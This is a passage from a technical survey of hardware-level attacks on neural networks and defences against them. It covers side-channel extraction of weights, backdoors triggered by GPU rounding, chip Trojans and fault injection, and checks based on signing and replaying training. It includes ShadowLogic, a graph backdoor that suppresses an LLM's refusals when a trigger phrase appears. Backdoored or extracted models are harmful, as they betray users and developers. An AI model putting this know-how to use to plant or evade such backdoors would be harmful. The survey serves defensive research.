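| 9 | 9, 27, 45, 63 | 2, 4, 4, 6 | 0.35 |

The best guess is 5. A weight of 10 would fit equally well, because doubling a whole number only adds a zero to the end of its binary form. Attacks on real models also have to rule out such alternatives.

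The chip stores the running sum of a unit's products as it goes:

z<sub>i+1</sub> = z<sub>i</sub> + w<sub>i</sub>x<sub>i</sub>

Once the attacker has the first weight, they can calculate the running sum after the first product and guess the second weight from the next sum. Once they have all the weights in a layer, they can calculate its outputs, which are the inputs to the next layer. The attacker never has to guess all the weights at once, but a wrong guess can make later guesses wrong too.

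### Recovering the architecture

The architecture is much easier to recover than the weights, because each type and size of layer has its own timing and pattern. In *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU*, Horváth, Chmielewski and colleagues (2024) ran 15 well-known image classifiers on the Jetson Nano, a small NVIDIA computer for devices such as cameras and robots. They trained a separate network to recognise the architecture from a single electromagnetic trace, and it was right for 99% of 900 test traces. The test models had random weights that did not occur in the training set, so the weights barely affect the overall shape of a trace.

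The team assumed that the attacker knew the device was running one of the 15 architectures and could practise on an identical device. In the experiment, they used the same device for practice and attack. A company could make identification harder by designing its own network. But the team also told individual layers apart in a small test network, so an attacker could in principle piece together an unfamiliar design.

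### Weights on simple processors

*CSI Neural Network* (Batina, Bhasin and colleagues, 2018) started this line of research by attacking small fully connected networks on an ARM Cortex-M3, a cheap processor for embedded devices. The attack recovered the activation functions, the number of layers and units, the number of output classes and the weights. According to *BlackJack*, the recovered networks lost less than 1 percentage point of accuracy compared with the originals. They were complete working copies, but the networks were small and the processor carries out its operations one after another, so each multiplication has its own place in the trace.

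Later attacks on FPGAs often made the problem easier in other ways. Several of those listed in *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Embedded Neural Networks* (2021) targeted binarised networks, in which each weight has only two possible values. One also required the attacker to know the architecture and hardware design details.

Full-precision weights are much harder to guess, since an FP32 number has over four billion possible bit patterns. In *Guess My Weight*, Fillo, Mikulec and colleagues (2026) recovered one exactly, using a second device of the same type whose weights the attacker can set. They recorded 50,000 traces on it with 500 random sets of weights and grouped the traces by the Hamming weight of the first product. For each group, they calculated the typical measurements and the noise around them. They then recorded new traces on the target and looked for the weight whose predicted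 groups best explained them.

They searched in stages to avoid testing every number. They began with 40,001 evenly spaced candidates between −2 and 2, refined the six best, and finally compared 22,550 exact FP32 values. The true weight was 1.43, and the six best candidates included half and a quarter of that value, much like 5 and 10 in the example above. The attack found the weight to the last bit in 99% of trials with 171 traces and in every trial with 263 or more.

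This result is impressive, but it covers only the first weight of the first layer, where the attacker chooses the input directly and has no earlier sum to calculate. The team also practiced on the same board it attacked. Boards of the same type differ slightly, so a real attacker might need more traces.

### Weights on graphics processors

A graphics processor is a noisier target because it runs many calculations at once and doesn't always schedule them at the same moment. BarraCUDA was the first to recover weights from one. It attacked two Jetson devices, one running FP16 weights and the other INT8, and assumed that the attacker knew the model's architecture and could open the device.

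Recording the traces took ten days on the older device and one day on the newer one, and aligning them took another day or two. After that, each weight took five or six minutes to compute. The team concluded that a well-resourced attacker could extract models of moderate size. EfficientNet-B0, the base version of the family they attacked, has 5.3 million parameters. At six minutes each, computing them all would take 60 years on one machine, or about three weeks on 1,000 machines.

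In *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026), many of the same researchers attacked Tensor Cores, the circuits that do most of the matrix multiplication on recent NVIDIA chips. BarraCUDA had predicted the leakage of one thread, a single stream of calculations. *Kraken* added up the predictions for all threads in a group that use the same weight at the same time. The team recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer network, using an average of 100,000 to 300,000 traces per weight instead of millions. Each weight also affects a trace at several moments, and combining three of them cut the number of traces needed to about 10,000 in one example. To keep the attack manageable, the team set three out of every four inputs to zero, so that each stored result depended on a single unknown weight.

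They also measured a language model, Llama 3.2 1B, running on an RTX 4090 consumer graphics card, with an antenna 100 centimetres away behind glass. Recordings of this kind clearly showed how many tokens the model generated. To test whether weights could be recovered, the team assumed that the attacker already knew the first seven weights in a row and wanted the eighth, which had 5,106 candidate values. After two million traces, the correct value ranked first in one of the model's matrices, fifth in another and twelfth in a third.

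Kraken says nobody can yet exploit this in practice. An attacker who doesn't know the seven neighbouring weights might have to test about 2⁴⁴, or 18 trillion, combinations for each weight. That method also requires the other inputs to stay constant, which is difficult because a language model converts each token into a fixed list of numbers that the attacker can't adjust separately.

The team points out that an attacker may not need to extract all the weights. Many developers adapt a public model with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a few small additional matrices. An attacker who has the public model would only need to extract these matrices. However, even a small LoRA addition to one 2,048 by 2,048 matrix has 32,768 weights, and the team did not extract any LoRA matrices.

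### Why a working copy is harder

In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) tested whether correlation analysis can recover a whole trained network. They simulated the traces, at first without noise. The table shows how many traces the attacker needed to recover a copy as accurate as the original, with the encryption method AES for comparison.

| Target | Layers | Secret values | Traces needed without noise |
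|---|---|---|---|
| AES | 1 round attacked | 16 bytes | Fewer than 10 |
| Small image classifier | 8 | About 550,000 weights | About 5,000 |
| VGG-11 | 11 | About 9.7 million weights | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | About 11 million weights | More than 200,000 |

The attack on ResNet-18 failed despite using over $5,000 of computing. ResNet-18 has only slightly more weights than VGG-11 but almost twice as many layers, so depth seems to matter more than size. In VGG-11, 500 traces were enough for the second layer, 1,000 for the third, 2,000 for the fourth and 5,000 for the fifth.

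Deeper layers are harder to attack because correlation analysis needs varied data. A classifier discards whatever doesn't help it choose a class, unlike a cipher, which scrambles its data more with every step. Many inputs to the deeper layers are therefore zero or nearly the same for every picture, so different guesses at a parameter lead to the same predicted leakage. The attack worked better with natural images than with the random inputs used in earlier studies, probably because natural images produce more varied data in these layers.

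The other problem is that rounding can hide the difference between two weights. FP16 numbers between 8 and 16 are about 0.0078 apart. If the running sum is 8 and the next input is 0.01, a weight of 0.2 adds 0.002 and a weight of 0.3 adds 0.003. Both sums round back to 8, so measuring that sum cannot distinguish the weights. Even with 150,000 perfect traces, the team could not recover every weight of the small classifier exactly.

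Rounding also makes it less important to recover the weights exactly. A small error in a weight often disappears when the sum is rounded, and a ReLU removes errors in negative values. This is why the copy of the small classifier recovered from 5,000 traces was as accurate as the original, although many of its weights were slightly off.

The attack recovered far fewer weights when the team added realistic noise. They estimated the noise level by adjusting it until their simulation reproduced BarraCUDA's results. With 12.24 million traces of a trained EfficientNet-B0, they recovered 33.9% of the weights in the first layer and 1.7% in the second.

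This weakens BarraCUDA's conclusion about models of moderate size more than its other claims. According to Qaiss and colleagues, the earlier attack used random weights and, when guessing each weight, used the true values of the previous ones. With the same advantages, their simulation recovered 86% of the weights in the first layer and 76% in the second. Horvath, Batina and Yarom worked on both papers, so the correction comes partly from the original researchers.

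The new paper doesn't affect attacks that identify architectures, which don't depend on the weights, and the small networks on simple processors have few layers and little noise. Kraken's recovery of a first layer also stands, but it provides little evidence about deeper layers. Qaiss and colleagues tested only FP16 and suggest that integer models may be easier to extract. They also predicted the leakage of one thread at a time, and Kraken's better predictions would presumably reduce the number of traces needed. They doubt that better measurements alone will be enough to extract full modern models, and note that GPT-3 has 96 layers.

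Partial copies still have some value. When the team kept the recovered layers and retrained the rest, they needed much less training data to match the original's accuracy. Images altered slightly to fool the partial copy were also more likely to fool the original.

### Reading weights through memory faults

An attacker can also use Rowhammer to read data. Whether a weak memory cell flips depends partly on the bits stored in neighbouring rows, so the attacker can infer some of the victim's bits by watching for flips in their own memory. The preprint *DeepSteal* (2021) applied this idea to a remote machine that runs a model. The attack requires no probe, and because the attacker reads stored bits directly, the depth of the network and the rounding of sums don't affect it.

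The attacker recovers only some of the bits and fills in the rest by training. If the first two bits of an INT8 weight are 01, for example, the weight must be between 64 and 127. The attacker trains a substitute model on ordinary data and adds a penalty that keeps each weight close to the values its known bits allow.

An attacker can copy a model's weights directly from a graphics card that is vulnerable to the GPUBreach page-table attack, so they don't need a side channel.

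### Countermeasures and their costs

Masking splits a secret value into random parts, with a new split for every run. A weight of 5 could be 12 and −7 in one run and −3 and 8 in the next. The device multiplies each part by the input separately, so neither product correlates with the weight. This doubles the number of multiplications and requires fresh random numbers for every run. A ReLU can't be applied to each part separately. If the input is 1, the correct output is 5, but applying the ReLU to 12 and −7 gives 12 and 0, which sum to 12. The device needs a slower procedure for the ReLU that never recombines the parts. An attacker can still combine the leakage of both parts, but this takes many more traces.

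Shuffling performs the multiplications in a random order. If there are 100 of them, the one the attacker wants happens at the expected moment in only 1% of traces. The correlation falls to about a hundredth, so the attacker needs roughly 10,000 times as many traces as without shuffling. Adding up the measurements from all 100 moments reduces this to about 100 times as many. BlackJack built the shuffling into hardware, and in its tests the weights recovered from one protected network gave an accuracy of only 11.7%. Shuffling requires additional circuitry and makes memory access less orderly. The less orderly access probably matters more on a graphics processor, which is fast partly because it reads long blocks of weights in sequence.

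Isolation stops attacks from programs on the same machine. A customer who rents a whole machine doesn't share its caches, memory or graphics card with strangers, but pays for capacity that may sit idle. To prevent timing leaks, the developer can make every operation take as long as the slowest one and stop skipping multiplications by zero, but this makes the model run slower.

Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues consider metal shielding sufficient against distant antennas, but it is much less useful if the attacker can open the device. NVIDIA responded to BarraCUDA by advising users to prevent physical access. This is sensible advice for a data centre, but a company that sells cameras can't follow it because its customers own the devices.

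### How leakage helps an attacker alter a model

Some attacks on parameters don't require any leaked information. Lin and colleagues wrecked image classifiers on a graphics card without knowing their weights. Other attacks only need the attacker to know the model's architecture. With that knowledge, an attacker can prepare a subnet replacement in advance, and one electromagnetic trace may be enough to identify the architecture.

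Identifying the architecture can also reveal the weights indirectly. If a company runs a public model without changes, the attacker can download the same weights and plan precise bit flips on a private copy. The trace doesn't show whether the company has fine-tuned the model, so the attacker would have to check, perhaps by comparing its answers with the public model's.

Precise bit flips are much harder to plan against a private model. A backdoor made with a few flips depends on particular weights, often in the last layers, where extraction works worst. An approximate copy might be good enough, because flipping the top exponent bit enlarges an FP16 weight by the same factor whether it is 0.0156 or 0.0157. A small error would hardly change the plan, but a wrong sign would change it. None of these papers tests whether an extracted copy is accurate enough to choose the bits. FooBaR's requirements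 are easier to meet if the attacker disturbs the first layer, where weights are easiest to recover.

The 2023 forum post *Gradient hacking via actual hacking* raised the related question of whether leaked answers could affect a model during training. That question remains open.

Extracting a model with a probe seems most useful when many devices run the same model. Someone who can open a device and measure it for ten days could probably change its memory more directly. But if a manufacturer installs identical weights in every camera it sells, an attacker can buy one, extract what they need at home, and use that information to plan an attack on cameras they can only reach remotely.

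## Hidden behaviour that depends on the hardware

Two chips that both work correctly can return slightly different results for the same parameters and input. An attacker can tune a model so that this small difference changes the model's answer. A backdoor can also depend on the hardware more directly, if the chip contains half of the backdoor or if the attacker triggers it by disturbing the chip.

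### Why working chips disagree

A computer rounds the result of every floating-point addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in bfloat16, which has no numbers between 1 and about 1.0078.

- Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043. Adding 1 gives 1.0043, which is closer to 1.0078 than to 1, so the result is 1.0078.
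- Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1.0016, which rounds to 1. Adding 0.0027 then gives 1.0027, which also rounds to 1.

In FP32, both orders give the same total for these numbers, but the order still matters for others, such as 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2.

A graphics card splits a unit's sum of products into parts, computes them in parallel and combines the results. The software library splits the sum differently on different types of card. NVIDIA's Tensor Cores also round their intermediate sums in undocumented ways that vary between generations. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) ran seven matrix multiplications in FP32 on three types of card with NVIDIA's standard library. None of the seven gave identical results on all three. Where two cards gave different results, at least 88% of the output values differed,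 though by no more than five millionths of the output's scale.

The rounding differences come from the type of card and its software. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that different cards of the same type produced identical outputs when the software, the number format and the way the model was split across cards were also the same. An attacker can therefore practise on one card and expect the same rounding on a victim's card of that type, if it is set up the same way.

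Rounding rarely changes a classifier's answer, because the winning class usually leads by far more than the rounding error. But it can when two classes are almost tied. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (Möller, Imgrund and colleagues, 2026) describes a calculation that should give exactly 1 but gave 0.99999994 on an A100 and 0.99999905 on an H100. If this number were the logit for cat, and the logit for dog were 0.9999995 on both cards, the A100 would answer cat and the H100 would answer dog.

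Near-ties between possible next tokens are common in language models, and one changed token can alter the rest of the reply. In experiments that involved no attacker, Yuan and colleagues tested models on 12 combinations of card type, number of cards and batch size, always taking the most probable token. In one example, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, but in another run "have" was slightly more probable, at 46.65% to 46.64%. For one small reasoning model, accuracy on a set of 30 competition problems had a standard deviation across the combinations of 9 percentage points in bfloat16 and 0 in FP32.

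### Making the card type the trigger

Möller and colleagues tune an image classifier so that it gives different answers to one chosen image on two types of card. They first train the model on one card until the image's correct class is almost tied with another class, penalising changes to the weights so that other images are hardly affected. They then make many slight variants of the model and run each on both cards until they find one whose answer differs between the cards. Some variants only reorder the model's units, which leaves the function mathematically unchanged but changes the order of the additions. Others have a few flipped bits in the weights.

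They tested three ImageNet classifiers (ResNet-18, EfficientNetV2-S and a vision transformer) on five GPU set-ups: an H100, an A100, an A100 split by virtualisation, an A40 and a Quadro RTX 6000. For each pair of cards, they tried 100 random images, one at a time. The average success rate for each card was at least 94% in FP32, except for ResNet-18 on the two A100 set-ups, which computed identical results for that model and so left no difference to exploit. The altered models kept a median of 99.8% of their original performance. In a harder test, in which only one of the cards was supposed to give the wrong answer, success rates ranged from 64% to 99%.

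FP32 made language models much more consistent in Yuan and colleagues' tests, since smaller rounding differences cause fewer accidental disagreements. It doesn't stop this attack, because the attacker can compensate by moving the two classes closer together.

However, the backdoor works for only one image, or for a few at a lower success rate, whereas a patch trigger works on almost any picture. The input must also match the chosen image almost exactly. Backdoors survived random noise of up to about 1,000 units in the last digit of each input value, but failed quickly beyond that. For an FP32 value just below 1, this is about 0.00006, much less than one step of brightness in an ordinary photograph (1/255, or about 0.004). A new photograph of the same object would probably not trigger the backdoor, so the attacker would need to submit a particular file.

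The table shows how many of the backdoors still worked after a change to the inputs, the arithmetic or the model.

| Change | Vision transformer | EfficientNet | ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger batches | From almost none to almost all, depending on the set-up | Same | Same |
| Mixed precision instead of FP32 | About 25% | About 20% | About 10% |
| One step of fine-tuning on clean images | 6.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
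| Three steps of fine-tuning | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

Fine-tuning is far more effective against this backdoor than it was against Hong and colleagues' handcrafted backdoors, because this one depends on a tie so close that almost any change to the weights breaks it.

Möller and colleagues created all their backdoors with a batch size of one, so the card processed a single image at a time. A busy server usually groups requests from several users into a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. The attacker can't normally control which other requests arrive. The attack is therefore more plausible against a system that processes images one at a time than against a large public service.

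### Testing on one machine and deploying on another

Möller and colleagues consider a company that develops a model on one type of card and deploys it on another. The attacker must know both types of card, alter the model before deployment and later submit the chosen image. They probably also need to know the software versions, because a new library may add numbers in a different order.

The company's ordinary tests would miss the backdoor. Even if the chosen image were in a test set of 50,000, one wrong answer would lower accuracy by only 0.002 percentage points. Möller and colleagues didn't try any backdoor scanners, but Neural Cleanse would probably fail because this backdoor has no trigger pattern to find. If the company later investigates by running the image again on a development machine, the model classifies it correctly.

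Final tests and any investigation of a wrong answer should therefore use the same type of card, software and batch settings as the deployed system. An investigator who looks at the logits would see the near-tie. Some images are naturally ambiguous, so a near-tie alone proves little, but it is suspicious if the original model classified the same image with high confidence.

Another possible remedy is to make all cards add in the same order. Cooper and colleagues wrote replacement routines that do this, and all seven of their test multiplications then gave identical results on an A100, an L40S and an H100. They did not test the routines against backdoors, and the routines cover only a model's linear layers. The remaining differences in attention might be enough for an attacker, since Möller and colleagues' attack on the vision transformer worked just as well on pairs of cards whose results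 differed only in the linear and attention layers. For now, a few steps of fine-tuning seem the better defence, because they take little compute and Möller and colleagues have tested them.

### Half in the model and half in the chip

*HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) splits a backdoor between the model, which detects the trigger, and the chip, which changes the answer. The attack alters the weights of at most three units in the model so that they produce unusually high values when an image contains the trigger, a patch of 3 by 3 pixels. Nothing in the model connects these values to a wrong class, so the model classifies images with the patch correctly when it runs on a chip that hasn't been tampered with.

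The malicious chip has two small additional circuits, known as hardware Trojans. One checks whether the outputs of the altered units are all high, and the other raises the logit of the attacker's class if they are. The first circuit needs no arithmetic, because every positive FP32 value of 16 or more has an exponent field above 130, so the circuit can recognise a high value by comparing eight bits with a fixed number. A chip that had to recognise the patch without using altered units in the model would need much more circuitry.

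The team tested classifiers for handwritten digits, traffic signs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. With the malicious chip, the attack success rate was 100% with one altered unit and between 93% and 100% with three. Without the chip, the rate was at most 0.6%. The largest drop in clean accuracy was 2.8 percentage points, on ImageNet. The circuits can also combine conditions. In one test, the chip changed the answer only if two different patches were present. A counter could also keep the backdoor inactive until the device had processed a certain number of images.

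Six detection methods failed to find the backdoor in the model, but four of them did little or no better against the ordinary weight-edited backdoor that the team used for comparison. The benefit of splitting the backdoor is clearest with the other two, IBD-PSC and TED, which look for triggered images. They recognised most images that activated the ordinary backdoor, but did no better than chance on images that activated HAMLOCK's. Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight* overstates the contrast when it reports that these tools catch the ordinary version almost every time.

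Fine-tuning didn't remove the altered units either, even when the defender trained on images with the patch and their correct labels. The model already classified these images correctly, so training had little error to correct.

The evidence that the chip would pass inspection is weaker. Amgain and colleagues designed the circuits with commercial software but did not manufacture a chip. They estimated that the circuits would take up at most 0.1% of the chip's area. They also estimated that the circuits would add 0.05% or less to the power use of two designs, but 1.1% to 3.4% to that of a third, very compact one. The team argues that normal manufacturing variation would hide such small additions, but ran no hardware tests to check.

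An inspector can find the backdoor more easily by comparing the two halves. If an operator saved some of the device's inputs and ran them through the same weights on an ordinary computer, a triggered image would produce a different answer from the one the device gave. Rounding would not explain the difference, because the added circuit pushes one logit far above the rest. The comparison works only if the saved inputs include a triggered image. Amgain and colleagues propose that chip-design tools check the compiled model against the chip's layout, but no such tool exists yet. Team member Swarup Bhunia told Help Net Security that inspecting the manufactured silicon and monitoring the model's internal values during operation could also work. He expects the method to carry over to language models on custom chips, which his group is studying.

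### A physical fault as the trigger

An attacker who can't tamper with a chip's design can instead disturb an unmodified chip. In *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection*, Hommes, Dankbaar and colleagues (2026) store a complete backdoor in the model, triggered by one particular value inside the network that ordinary images don't produce. To create that value, the attacker disturbs the processor with an electromagnetic pulse or a brief drop in voltage. This changes a temporary result and leaves the parameters unchanged, unlike a Rowhammer attack on stored weights.

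The team used small INT8 classifiers for MNIST and CIFAR-10 on an ARM Cortex-M4, a common processor in embedded devices. In most versions, they trained the model to choose class 7 whenever one byte in a layer's output had an unusually high value. They also made a version by editing the weights of a model that was already trained.

The fault success rate, which is the share of attempts that changed the byte as intended, was between 6% and 34% for electromagnetic pulses and between 32% and 100% for voltage drops. Once the byte had changed, the model chose class 7 every time. Only 13% of pulses worked against the processor's optimised multiplication instruction, and the first success came after a median of six attempts. The attack is therefore fairly reliable if the attacker can try again, but not if there is only one chance. Some failed attempts also crash the processor, which its owner might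 notice.

The team tried four detectors on the models: Neural Cleanse, STRIP, Activation Clustering and ABS.

| Place of the trigger | Detectors that found it, MNIST | Detectors that found it, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| One pixel of the image | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Output of the first convolutional layer | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Output of the second convolutional layer | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

Most of these detectors look for a trigger in the input image, but this backdoor's trigger never appears there. When the team adapted STRIP by injecting the fault during the test, STRIP detected the backdoor almost perfectly but also rejected nearly every clean image. A defender could instead place extreme values in a copy of the model, one at a time, and check whether any of them makes the model assign every image to the same class. This would take a long time for a large model, and the team did not try it.

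The detector tests seem to cover only the trained backdoors. The edited version should be easier to find, because the edit sets whole groups of weights to zero and others to the largest value INT8 allows. Anyone who inspected the weights would probably notice this.

The device can also detect faults by performing an operation twice, with a different random number mixed in each time, and comparing the results. Hommes and colleagues tested this by firing 500 pulses at a protected memory operation. The check raised an alarm for 21.4% of them, and no fault went undetected. Protecting the multiplication instruction this way replaces it with ten instructions, which would make the model roughly ten times slower. Two well-timed faults could still defeat the check, although the team's equipment could not produce them quickly enough.

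### How realistic the supply chains are

The hardware-triggered backdoor requires the least access. Anyone can upload an altered model to a public platform, and it is not hard to guess that a company uses A100s or H100s. But the attacker can only make the model give a wrong answer for one file, and the effect is lost if the company fine-tunes the model. The attack might be worthwhile against a filter that decides whether to let a particular file through.

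HAMLOCK requires a dishonest chip designer or manufacturer who also has the model's weights. Amgain and colleagues describe two ways this could happen. In one, the victim downloads an altered model and then happens to send it to a manufacturer working with the same attacker, which seems unlikely unless the attacker can influence the choice. In the other, the victim trains its own model and the manufacturer alters it. This needs only one dishonest company, but they assume that nobody inspects the model afterwards, so the manufacturer could install an ordinary backdoor and leave the chip alone. Dividing the backdoor between the weights and the chip is most useful if the customer trusts the chip but inspects the weights.

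The attack also assumes a custom chip rather than a general-purpose GPU or CPU. The team cites earlier findings of backdoors in other kinds of chip, but concedes that few incidents involving AI accelerators have been observed. A state with influence over a manufacturer seems the most plausible attacker.

The fault-triggered backdoor requires an altered model and someone close to the device each time it is triggered. Hommes and colleagues practised on an identical board and added a signal to the program to time the fault. A real attacker would have to work out the timing from the device's emissions, which is harder but possible. Someone who could alter the model and stand beside the device could usually plant an ordinary backdoor instead and hold its trigger up to the camera. A fault would be preferable if the model had to pass a scan for ordinary backdoors, or if a visible trigger would attract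 attention.

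## Checking parameters against a trusted copy

A swapped checkpoint, an inserted subnet and a flipped bit all change the model's parameters from the ones its developer produced. Anyone with a trusted copy can detect the change by comparing the two, without knowing the trigger or understanding what the altered weights compute. The comparison is exact and takes little computation for a finished model in a file. It is much harder during training, because the correct values change at every step. A model in use needs repeated checks, because its parameters can change in memory after loading.

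### Hashes and signatures

A defender can store a short cryptographic hash of the trusted copy instead of the copy itself. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any length into 256 bits. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one bit of the file changes about half the bits in the hash. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash.

Simple checksums catch most accidental errors, but they lack this last property because an attacker can choose changes that leave the checksum the same. For example, if the checksum is the sum of the weights and the weights are 3, 5 and 2, an attacker can change them to 4, 4 and 2, and the sum is still 10.

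The hash itself also has to come from a trustworthy place. An attacker who can replace a model on a download page can often replace the hash printed next to it. Digital signatures solve this problem:

1. The developer creates two matching keys, keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key.
2. The developer hashes the checkpoint and uses the private key to compute a signature from the hash.
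3. A user downloads the checkpoint and the signature, and hashes the file they received.
4. The user's program tests with the public key whether the signature fits this hash.

If the test succeeds, the file contains exactly the bytes that someone with the private key signed. The test doesn't show how those bytes were produced or how the model behaves. It also depends on having the right public key, because an attacker can sign an altered model with their own key, and a program that uses whatever key comes with the file will accept it.

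### A signed manifest for a large model

Large models consist of many files, so the developer signs a manifest, which is a list of the files' hashes. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool for signing models in April 2025.

Fogel and colleagues built a verifier of this kind and tested it on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the model they had backdoored. The verifier checks the signature on the manifest, then hashes every file again and does not load the model if a file is missing, added or changed. It accepted the original checkpoint, rejected the backdoored one, and flagged exactly the six arrays of weights that the attack had altered.

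Any sound hash would have produced this result, so the test mainly confirms that the procedure works on a model of this size. It also shows why the manifest has to cover the whole model. The attack left the model's lookup table of 51 billion parameters unchanged, so hashing only the table would not have detected it, and neither would hashing only the main network. If a developer distributes such a table separately, the manifest must also record which version of the network it belongs to. Otherwise an attacker could pair a genuine table with a genuine network from a different version.

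Fogel and colleagues name three gaps. A developer may sign a model that is already corrupt, as would happen after most of the training-time attacks described earlier. An attacker may take over the signing system or the software that builds the release, and produce valid signatures. Finally, the weights may change after the check, as they do in Rowhammer attacks and did in the early subnet attack that replaced weights while a program was loading them.

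The second gap depends largely on who can use the private key. Banerjee and Aarne recommend strict access controls, logs that nobody can alter, and programmes against insider threats. They note that the research organisation RAND has published a framework for protecting weights from theft but that none exists for protecting their integrity, and they want NIST to write voluntary guidance. Requiring signatures from two people in different teams would make it harder for one insider to release an altered model.

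### The instructions around the weights

Deployment formats such as ONNX store a model's weights together with its computation graph, which lists the operations to perform and their order. Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring (2025), in *ShadowLogic*, put a backdoor in the graph without changing the existing weights. They ran 100 harmless and 100 harmful requests through a model and calculated the average difference in its internal values between the two sets. They then added operations that use this difference to suppress refusals, but only if the prompt contains a trigger phrase.

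With the trigger, the attack success rate on harmful requests was 62% for Phi-3 mini and 70% for Llama 3.2 3B, compared with 0% for the unmodified models. Responses took 1.2% longer. Hashes of the original weight arrays would still match.

This attack would change the hash of the complete ONNX file, so a developer can prevent it by signing the whole file. Schulz and colleagues recommend signing the full graph, keeping a public registry of hashes for official releases, and comparing every deployed graph with a stored one. Software libraries need the same protection, because the GPUBreach attack ruined a model through a library without changing any weights.

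Converting a signed model, by compressing it or optimising its graph, changes its bytes, so the original signature no longer applies. Comparing outputs before and after is an imperfect substitute because legitimate conversions can change them too. Schulz and colleagues cite a study of more than 500 ONNX models in which 9.2% of optimisations crashed or gave an invalid model, and nearly 30% of the classifiers changed in accuracy. It is safer to repeat the conversion from the signed original and compare the hashes of the two converted models, provided the conversion program always gives the same result.

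### Why training is the hard case

During training, the correct checkpoint at step 1,001 differs from the one at step 1,000 in nearly every weight. Nobody can know the new checkpoint's hash until someone has computed that step.

Hashing protects a checkpoint in storage. The training program can hash each checkpoint when saving it, keep the signed hash somewhere else, and resume only from a file that matches. This would stop a storage administrator from swapping the model between a save and a restart. It would not detect a change made in the accelerators' memory before the save, because the program would then hash the altered weights.

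Some fine-tuning runs leave part of the model frozen, so the fingerprint of those parameters stays fixed. *OVIG* (2026), a scheme for checking training done by an outside provider, checks them separately in the returned model. For all other parameters, the reference has to come from repeating the training computation.

### Recording a run and replaying parts of it

Repeating the whole run would double the computation, so checkers repeat randomly chosen parts. The trainer first has to commit to a history of the run. OVIG's scheme splits a run of N steps into ⌈N/s⌉ intervals of s steps, and the provider commits to the training state, including the optimiser's, at every boundary. The first state must be the agreed starting checkpoint, and the last must be the returned model. A run of 10,000 steps with 100 steps per interval has 100 intervals and 101 states.

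The trainer can commit to a state by publishing its hash, which prevents them from substituting another state later. *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) defines a Merkle tree, which combines many hashes into one. In the simplest form, a program hashes every item, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until only one hash, called the root, is left. Changing any item changes the root. To prove that one of 1,024 items belongs to the tree with a published root, the trainer has to supply only ten other hashes, or 320 bytes with SHA-256.

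*SciCheck* (2026) describes how to choose and check the parts:

1. For each segment of the run, the trainer records the starting checkpoint, the batches of data used and the final weights, and commits to them.
2. A random draw selects some segments. The randomness must not exist before the commitment, so that the trainer can't know which segments to compute honestly. The next block of a blockchain can supply it.
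3. The checker loads the starting checkpoint of each selected segment, repeats its steps on the recorded batches and compares the result with the recorded final weights.

Replaying k of K segments takes k/K of the original computation. If t segments contain tampering, the chance of selecting at least one of them is roughly

1 − (1 − t/K)<sup>k</sup>.

Replaying only some of a run's segments, like spot-checking a pipeline, will probably miss a single overwrite. Suppose a run has 1,000 segments and the checker replays 50, which adds 5% to the computation. The chance of catching the attacker is 5% if they tampered with one segment, about 40% with ten, and over 99% with 100.

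The committed states allow two checks for a single overwrite that take less computation than replay. The first compares hashes to confirm that each segment starts with exactly the weights the previous one ended with. If the hashes match, the overwrite must have happened within a segment, and the second check looks for weight changes too large to come from training. With Adam, a weight usually moves by no more than about the learning rate in one step. At a learning rate of 0.0001, that is about 0.01 over 100 steps, so a 100-step segment in which some weight changes by 0.3 should be replayed. This check would miss an overwrite that changes weights by no more than training normally does.

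Saving training states also takes a lot of storage. FP32 weights and Adam's two running averages take up 12 bytes per parameter, so one state of a 7-billion-parameter model takes up 84 gigabytes, and 1,000 states take up 84 terabytes. SciCheck reduces this by drawing segments while training continues, so the trainer can delete the rest and never stores more than one epoch of checkpoints plus the drawn segments. *Training Witnesses* (2026) identifies slow recording at every step as the main drawback of earlier methods. Its method uses fast fingerprints of the training state and waits for the full state to finish copying only at the steps selected for replay.

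### Rounding differences in a replay

As in a pipeline, the checker has to tolerate small rounding differences between the replayed and the recorded weights. SciCheck compares the difference with the distance that the weights moved during the segment, which can be written as

d = ‖W<sub>replay</sub> − W<sub>recorded</sub>‖ / ‖W<sub>recorded</sub> − W<sub>start</sub>‖.

If a segment moved the weights by a distance of 2 and the replay ends 0.01 away from the recorded result, d is 0.005.

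If the limit is 1%, an attacker can push the weights in a chosen direction during each segment by 1% of that segment's movement. After 1,000 segments, these pushes could add up to ten times the movement of a typical segment, unless the honest training counteracts them. Shorter segments give rounding differences less time to grow, but the trainer has to record more states. If the checker can replay on an identical set-up that rounds the same way, it can reject any difference.

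An exact match proves only that the declared program and data produce the recorded weights. Replaying the training on poisoned data gives the same poisoned model. The replay will also match if the trainer's library rearranges the initial weights, as in the attack by Grosse and colleagues, and the checker uses the same library. The checker should get the software from an independent source and inspect the data separately.

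### Proofs of training

A cryptographic proof of training would make replay unnecessary. The trainer would compute a proof that the declared steps lead to the final weights, and anyone could check it with little computation. The proof would cover every step, so the checker would no longer depend on having drawn the right segment. A zero-knowledge proof would also keep the weights and data secret.

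The obstacle is the amount of computation required. *Training Witnesses* lists some methods that work only for tiny architectures, a zero-knowledge system for fully dense networks, and a formal sketch that relies on dedicated hardware. Baser and colleagues report that proving a single answer from a large language model already takes minutes, because the method converts every operation into a large system of equations. Proving a training run would take longer, because training repeats a more demanding computation over a huge number of examples. For large models, replaying samples is more realistic at present.

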